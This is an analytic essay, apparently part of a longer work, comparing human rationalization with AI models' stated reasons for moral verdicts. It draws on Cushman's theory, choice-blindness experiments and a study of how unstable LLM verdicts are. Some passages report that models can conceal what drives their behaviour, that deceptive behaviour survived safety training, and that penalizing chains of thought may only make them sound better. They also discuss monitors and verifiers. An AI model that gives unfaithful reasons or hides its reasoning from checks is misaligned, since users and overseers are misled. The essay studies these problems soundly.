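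Explaining this by reward doesn't address the point about sincerity. When experimenters planted a reason in models' reasoning, some of the resulting text looked like deliberate concealment, and the internal activity of one small model resembled flattery more than dishonesty. Neither result shows what a model believes. Human sincerity is also less certain than the argument assumes, because the students who denied that race mattered had a reason to deny it even if they knew that it did.

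### Learning from people who rationalize

Models learned to give reasons from text by people, many of whom were rationalizing. We should therefore expect the two sets of rationales to look alike even if the processes behind them have nothing in common. The effect of this on the evidence can be written in terms of odds:

odds after seeing the likeness = odds before × P(likeness if the processes are similar) / P(likeness if they are different)

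Suppose someone thinks there is a 20 percent chance that the processes are similar, which is odds of 1 to 4. They expect the texts to look alike with probability 0.95 if the processes are similar, and 0.90 if they are different, because the model learned from human text. Seeing the likeness then raises their estimate only to about 21 percent. If a system that had never encountered human reasons produced the same likeness, the second probability might be 0.05, and the estimate would rise to about 83 percent. (All these figures are invented.)

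The argument applies to any human pattern in the training text, including people's ratings of taboo stories, which models' ratings follow. If a model answered "Tide" when asked to name a detergent and explained that its mother uses it, we would learn almost nothing from the explanation about how it chose that answer.

But the argument shows only that the likeness is weak evidence of a shared process, not that the processes are different. People also learn reasons from others, like the children who say that hitting is wrong because you get punished, and a reason learned from a parent can still serve as a rationalization. A network might even need to represent what writers are trying to protect in order to predict their excuses well. That would bring it closer to the human process, though a novelist can write a convincing excuse for a character without sharing the character's motive.

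Better evidence would come from changing something that the training text doesn't already determine. Howe and Carroll partly did this by choosing which side to reward and watching the one-sided reasoning increase during training. The model may have learned its excuses from human writing, but that doesn't explain why the same model defended safety after one kind of training and risk after another kind.

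Copying alone would make the models' reasons resemble people's, so the differences also need an explanation. People typically give stage 4 reasons about half the time, while the models in *Reasoning or Rhetoric?* did so in 10 percent of their responses. Raters may have preferred loftier reasons. The models may also have copied an unusual group of people, because philosophers and psychologists wrote much of the text about Heinz and the trolley problem. The kind of justification the adviser gives on the phone, perhaps that he is a decent man who made one mistake, probably appears less often in such writing.

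## Whether a model can be held to its reasons

The retired pharmacist's reasons may come too late to affect her verdict but still affect her next one. If she tells a caller on Monday that the colleague's clean record made the difference, a caller on Friday whose colleague has made three errors can reasonably expect stricter advice. By Friday she may be basing her advice on the colleague's record, even if on Monday she cited it only to justify a verdict she had already reached.

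### Cushman: people invent reasons and then adopt them

Cushman (2020), in *Rationalization is rational*, asks why people come to believe their own rationalizations. A flattering excuse can help someone who has an audience, but people also change their private preferences to fit what they think they did. In an experiment by Sharot and colleagues, participants thought they had made a subliminal choice between two holiday destinations, such as Greece and Thailand, but the experimenter had assigned one at random. Those who believed they had chosen Greece then liked it more.

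Psychologists usually explain rationalization by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when their thoughts don't fit their actions. People can't undo the action, so they change the thoughts. Cushman accepts the evidence for this but points out that it leaves open why dissonance evolved, just as explaining eating by hunger leaves open why hunger evolved. Rationalization seems harmful. Someone who wants cookies and knows they are in the kitchen, but wanders into the living room by mistake, would gain nothing by deciding that the cookies are there.

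His answer is that instincts, habits and social norms guide much of human behaviour, often well, without involving any belief about why an action is a good idea. For example, an infant crawls to an edge and pulls back by instinct. If the infant then explains this by concluding that heights are dangerous, it is wrong about why it pulled back but right about heights. In Fiji, a taboo forbids pregnant and nursing women to eat certain seafood, most of which is toxic. Most mothers comply because it is the norm. A mother who explains her compliance by deciding that the seafood is dangerous can go further than the taboo and also keep it away from her baby and sick relatives.

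An action fits many possible beliefs, so people need some way of choosing among them. Cushman describes the ideal version with Bayes' rule:

P(belief | action) ∝ P(action | belief) × P(belief)

Someone who recoils from a snake could explain it by a belief that snakes bite or that they shoot crossbows. Either belief would make recoiling sensible, but the second is very improbable given everything else the person knows. He thinks the mental process only approximates this rule and may be much simpler.

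Suppose the retired pharmacist recommends a quiet word out of habit. Over thirty years she saw colleagues stop admitting mistakes after someone reported them, though she no longer remembers the cases. When the caller asks why, she says, "People hide their errors if they expect to be reported." This thought played no part in her verdict, so it is a rationalization. But it may well be true, and she can now use it elsewhere, perhaps to recommend an anonymous error log. If the caller's remark about disloyalty had moved her instead, she would be drawing a general lesson about patient safety from one caller's feelings. A rationalization's value therefore depends on what produced the verdict, which she doesn't know.

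### Objections and replies

The journal published the article with commentaries, and several commentators objected that most rationalization protects the person who does it. Tierney and Uhlmann pointed to evidence that people who rationalize gender bias in hiring also show more of that bias. Cushman replied that there are two kinds of rationalization, self-serving and self-benefitting, and that researchers have mostly looked for harm from rationalization. He said they could also ask whether people who rationalize their charitable acts become more charitable. He conceded that the main question is whether the self-benefitting kind happens.

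Other commentators thought the effect too weak to matter. In the holiday experiment, the supposed choice moved later preferences by only 0.06 points on a six-point scale. Cushman answered that participants picked their destination by choosing between two nonsense words, and a sensible person should learn very little from such a choice. Someone in a travel agency who feels drawn to Greece can learn more by asking why. This explains why the small effect doesn't refute his theory, but it also means the experiment gives the theory little support. He found better support in De Neys's commentary. People who solve the bat-and-ball problem by intuition often can't say at first why their answer is correct, and work out a sound justification afterwards.

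The most important objection for moral verdicts is that a norm can survive without being right. The psychologist Jesse Graham pointed out that inherited values may be adaptive and still be immoral. Weinberg and Weinberg added that old instincts and norms may no longer suit a fast-changing world. Cushman largely agreed. For example, pharmacists may have a norm of covering for each other because it protects pharmacists, and someone who rationalizes that norm will end up with beliefs that also protect pharmacists.

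Some commentators, including Neil Levy, instead extended the theory by suggesting that people who keep to their stated reasons are easier to predict, and therefore easier to cooperate with. Reasons also let the listener adapt advice. In his reply, Cushman notes that "Eat these cookies!" is bad advice for someone with a peanut allergy, whereas "I eat these cookies because I love the peanuts in them" lets that person decide not to eat them. A caller could use the pharmacist's reasons in this way even if those reasons played no part in her verdict, provided they are true and she would apply them to the next case.

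### Attitudes that people were led to defend

There is good evidence that people keep an attitude after arguing for it, even when it was never theirs. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018) tested this in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*. In the first of two choice blindness experiments, 140 participants stated their opinions on political issues, and the researchers secretly reversed some of their answers. One group only had to confirm the altered answers, while another also had to argue for them. Participants accepted about half of the alterations. When they rated the same issues again a week later, their attitudes had moved towards the altered answers, and more so in the group that had given arguments.

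In his doctoral thesis, *The malleability of political attitudes*, Strandberg also identifies this invented reasoning as an important part of how the attitudes changed. The result supports Cushman's claim that people adopt what they have rationalized, but not his claim that this is useful, because the altered answers came from an experimenter and contained no experience for the arguments to draw on.

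Perhaps some participants remembered what they had argued and wanted to be consistent, without any change in conviction. That would be enough for someone who wants to hold them to their reasons.

### Where a model's reasons can persist

A person can keep an attitude during the week between sessions, but a model's reasons can influence its later verdicts only as text in the context or through a change to its parameters.

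Take a single conversation first. A user describes the colleague with the clean record (C₁), and the model gives the verdict "do not report" (V₁) and the clean record as its reason (R₁). The user then describes a second colleague, who has made three errors (C₂). The model draws its second verdict, V₂, from the probabilities

P(V₂ | C₁, V₁, R₁, C₂)

The earlier reason is part of the input, so it can make the model stricter about the second colleague. An experimenter could test this by keeping the first verdict and changing only the reason given for it. In an invented example, the model answers "report" in 80 of 100 runs after citing the clean record, but in only 50 of 100 after citing the benefits of a quiet word. The difference of 30 runs must come from the reason, because everything else in the conversation is the same.

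This influence is weaker than a commitment, because a new argument or a complaint from the user is also added to the context, after the reason.

If the user opens a new conversation the next morning and describes only the second colleague, the probabilities are

P(V₂ | C₂)

Nothing from the previous day's conversation carries over to a new one, and a reason the model gives one user doesn't affect its advice to others using it at the same time. Some chat products save notes about a user and add them to later conversations, so a reason can carry over if it is in the notes. The participants in the political study didn't need notes for their reasons to last.

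The third possibility is that a developer trains the model on its own rationales. Developers do train models on text that models wrote, usually after selecting the replies they prefer. Suppose a developer collects 100 replies to the pharmacist's question without the disloyalty remark and 100 with it, then deletes the remark from the prompts because it looks like an irrelevant personal comment. Of the 200 replies, 40 + 75 = 115, or 57.5 percent, give the verdict "do not report". A model that learned to match these data exactly would give this verdict in 57.5 percent of new runs in which nobody mentions disloyalty, up from 40 percent. The feelings of some users would have made the model more lenient towards everyone's colleagues, and it would have learned to justify that leniency with respectable reasons about clean records and quiet words.

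This resembles the process in Cushman's theory, since an unstated influence becomes a general policy. But Cushman expects people to benefit because their instincts, habits and norms have usually survived testing over time, and the disloyalty remark has never been tested.

We also don't know whether the model would adopt the reason or only the verdict. If it adopted the reason, it should become more lenient towards colleagues with clean records but not towards those with bad ones. However, Barez and colleagues cite evidence that models trained on random or corrupted reasoning steps have sometimes performed about as well as models trained on correct ones, so training on reasons doesn't guarantee that a model will use their content.

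People seem to adopt reasons by using them to defend a view, whereas a developer chooses which rationales go into a model's training data. The developer could therefore keep only the rationales whose reasons measurably affected the verdict, but nobody can filter a person's memory that way.

### How steady the verdicts are

Holding anyone to their reasons is difficult if their verdict depends on how the question is asked. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) uses 2,939 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B judged whether the narrator, the other person, everyone or no one was at fault. The researchers then altered either the story or the form of the question while trying to keep the moral conflict the same. Two people checked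 100 of the altered stories and agreed that the conflict was unchanged in all of them.

| What changed | Share of verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the same question again) | 8.3% |
| A trivial detail or sentence | 7.5% |
| A sentence meant to persuade, such as "Most people I talked to say I overreacted" | 10.8% |
| The narrative point of view | 24.3% |
| The model explains before it gives a verdict, not after | 22.8% |
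| The same instructions appear in the system message, not the user's message | 22.5% |
| No instructions, only the story | 55.0% |

Trivial edits to the story changed the verdicts no more than asking again did. Asking for the explanation before the verdict changed almost a quarter of the verdicts, although the story stayed the same. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva conclude that the form of the question matters more than any change to the story, but their comparison exaggerates this. They tested the forms of question on a smaller sample with equal numbers of the four verdicts. In the full set, more than half the verdicts blamed the other person, and those were by far the most stable. The smaller sample had a smaller share of them, so it would show more changes whatever the experimenter altered.

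Across the alternative forms of question, 1,715 verdicts changed from blaming the narrator to excusing them, and 395 changed the other way. Much of this imbalance probably comes from the version without instructions, where the share of verdicts that blamed only the narrator fell from 38.2 to 9.2 percent and 21 percent of replies gave no verdict. In that version, the models mostly offered support and practical advice, which another model sorted into verdicts. People who consult a chatbot don't normally ask it to choose from a list of who is to blame either. The pharmacist's model might therefore reassure a user who describes what happened but criticize the same user if they ask for a ruling.

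In one post, a man questioned his girlfriend's decision to drink caffeinated tea, which makes her anxious. Three of the four models gave the verdict that no one was at fault. When the researchers replaced his closing question with "I don't think I did anything wrong here", the verdict from three of the four was that he was at fault. Claude 3.7's reply now described his behaviour as "paternalistic", though he had done the same thing in both versions. His new confidence may be slight evidence about him, which the researchers acknowledge about edits of this kind. But a reader who saw only the second reply would think he was blamed for how he treated his girlfriend.

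Models that reason at length were hardly more stable. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva tested o3-mini, DeepSeek R1, QwQ-32B and Claude with extended thinking, and the models changed 19.4 percent of their verdicts. The researchers call this comparable to the 22 to 28 percent they found between pairs of structured questions in the other models. The rate is slightly lower, and the models differ in other ways, so the result rules out a large gain in stability but not a small one. All eight models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones may do better.

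The study included no people, so it can't show that models are less consistent than we are. How consistent people appear depends heavily on whether the same person answers both versions of a question. In the trolley study by Uhlmann and colleagues, the victim's name affected liberal students' verdicts when separate groups read the two versions, but students who read both gave almost the same answer to each. People who remember their first answer can make the second one match.

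Each run of a model in a separate conversation is more like a new participant than the same person answering again. A fair comparison with the students who read both versions would show the model both in one conversation. Models can also be very consistent without any memory. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times in 96.1 percent of the Reddit cases because the same parameters produced similar probabilities each time, and its earlier reasons had no effect on its later verdicts.

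### Practices built for people who rationalize

Asking for reasons is the simplest of the ways people have long dealt with each other's rationalizations. In people, the timing matters. Tetlock's participants judged more carefully when warned in advance that they would have to justify their judgments, whereas participants in the political study became more attached to a false answer by arguing for it. An employer who wants good advice from the pharmacist should therefore warn her before she hears the case, and should be wary of making her defend a verdict that may be wrong.

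Asking a model for its explanation first also changes its verdict, but we can't tell from the Reddit study whether the change is an improvement, because moral conflicts have no agreed correct answers. When the explanation came first, 20.5 percent of verdicts split the blame or assigned none, compared with 15.2 percent otherwise. The models may have considered both sides, or an explanation that mentions both sides may make a balanced verdict a more likely continuation.

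Cross-examination tests a person's reasons with further questions and evidence. Questions alone are an unreliable test for both people and models. The students whom Royzman and colleagues interviewed gave up reasons they still believed, and the models that Wu pressed to change a choice usually gave in. Repeatedly asking a model, "Are you sure it wasn't because I mentioned disloyalty?" may produce a confession that reflects the pressure more than how the model reached its verdict.

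Evidence from outside the conversation works better. Barez and colleagues note that, in critical fields, people can check someone's account against official documents and licensing. They found that researchers often accept a model's chain of thought without any such check. Of 1,000 recent papers on chains of thought, 21.7 percent relied on the written reasoning as an account of what the model had computed, and among medical papers the share was 14 of 35. (GPT-4o did the initial sorting, and a check by hand showed that it sometimes overstated what a paper claimed.)

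Sanctions are harder to transfer from people to models. A disciplinary board can suspend the pharmacist's licence, and she can change her advice to avoid this. A warning in a model's prompt may alter its reply, but only as any other text might, and no penalty follows for the model. Training can act somewhat like a sanction after the fact by making an unwanted kind of reply less probable. But if training penalizes the stated reasons, it may only make them sound better, as Bowen Baker and colleagues found with chains of thought. Barez and colleagues also cite work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues in which deceptive behaviour survived later safety training. A regulator can still penalize the company that offers the advice, whose managers do remember and plan. The penalty would have to depend on measured behaviour, such as how far a remark about disloyalty shifts the verdict, since a company can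 easily train a model to give better-sounding reasons.

People can also check their own thinking. Barez and colleagues describe activity in the anterior cingulate cortex that signals a mistake or conflict and can prompt a person to pay more attention. They suggest that a model might likewise monitor its own reasoning. It could predict the answer from its chain of thought and compare this with the answer it gives, or a separate module could do the slow, deliberate checking. They present these ideas as speculation, report no tests of them, and warn that a monitor could be as fallible as the process it monitors.

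A forecast of this kind detects mismatches between reasons and verdict, so it would catch a model that argued for reporting and then advised against it. It would miss most of the 68 silent rationales in the pharmacist case. Their usual fault is an omission, and an argument based on a clean record and a quiet word still leads naturally to "do not report".

The Reddit study partly tests whether checking makes verdicts steadier. A second model searched the reasoning for signs that the first had rechecked its conclusion, and found them in 45.8 percent of cases. When these signs appeared under all three forms of the question, the verdicts agreed across the forms 37.9 percent of the time, compared with 76.2 percent when the signs never appeared. QwQ-32B's reasoning often showed such checking, and its verdicts were the least stable of the reasoning models'.

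This doesn't show that checking makes verdicts worse. Different models tended to recheck the same stories, so difficult stories probably caused both the rechecking and the disagreement. A better test would add a second critical pass to a random half of one set of stories and compare how much the form of the question affects the verdicts in each half. For the pharmacist's case, the test would have to measure whether the second pass reduces the effect of the remark. If the pass left the verdict at 75 in 100 and produced a more thorough defence of the clean record, it would have made the problem worse.

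Barez and colleagues also propose training a second model as a verifier. It would learn from pairs of chains of thought for the same question to tell the one that produced the answer from the one that merely sounded plausible. The verifier would have to do more than Mercier and Sperber's human listener, who only has to judge whether an argument is good. It is an open question whether the two kinds of text differ in any way a verifier could learn.

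### One standard of transparency or two

If people can't accurately report the causes of their judgments, it may seem unfair to demand this of machines. The philosopher John Zerilli and colleagues argued in 2019 that many people hold automated decisions to an unrealistically high standard, perhaps because they overestimate how transparent human decisions are. On this view, an algorithm's decisions should be explained the way we expect judges and doctors to explain theirs, by giving reasons rather than describing the underlying mechanism.

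Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied in 2022 that some situations do justify holding algorithms to a higher standard, and applied their argument to automated transport. Barez and colleagues give three reasons for holding chains of thought in particular to a higher standard.

One difference is that models often aren't cross-examined about their reasons the way people are. That is a reason to treat the two alike. If nobody trusts a doctor's account without records to check it against, nobody should trust a model's account without something similar.

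Another difference is that people aren't normally trained to separate their thoughts from their words, whereas developers can train a model, even by accident, to conceal what drives its behaviour. People do learn tact and how to protect their reputations, which weakens the contrast. But no one can adjust a pharmacist's honesty across thousands of simultaneous conversations, as a company can with a model. The company may also profit when the model's advice sounds more principled than it is.

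The remaining reason is that we may inspect a model in ways that would be wrong to inspect a person. Nobody may force the adviser to take a brain scan because a caller doubts her advice, but researchers can examine a network's internal activity without violating anyone's privacy. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that the most detailed methods are expensive and scale poorly to large models, so for now this permission is less useful than it could be.

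A simpler test, which needs no access to the network's interior, is to ask the model the same question many times with and without the disloyalty remark and compare the verdicts. An 80 percent chance of detecting a difference between verdict rates of 40 and 75 percent, at the usual 5 percent significance level, requires about 28 runs of each version. Detecting a difference between 40 and 50 percent requires about 385. The retired pharmacist can't be tested this way, because she remembers her calls.

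Researchers do something close to this with people when they send employers matched job applications under different names. Such studies reveal a pattern across many employers but usually can't show what decided one employer's choice. Rerunning a model also gives only probabilities, but they apply to that model and that exact question. The same standard can therefore apply to people and models, that someone should check their stated reasons against their behaviour where possible. This standard requires more of models because their behaviour can be checked more closely.

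Reruns also have limits. Experimenters can remove only the features they suspect, and a model may react to one nobody thought of. Removing a sentence also changes the length and wording of the prompt, so a careful test needs a control that removes an irrelevant sentence instead. In the Reddit study, such edits changed verdicts about equally in both directions, so they should hardly affect the total. The result also holds only for the version of the model tested. The figures of 40 and 75 may not apply to a new version, even if it gives the same reasons.
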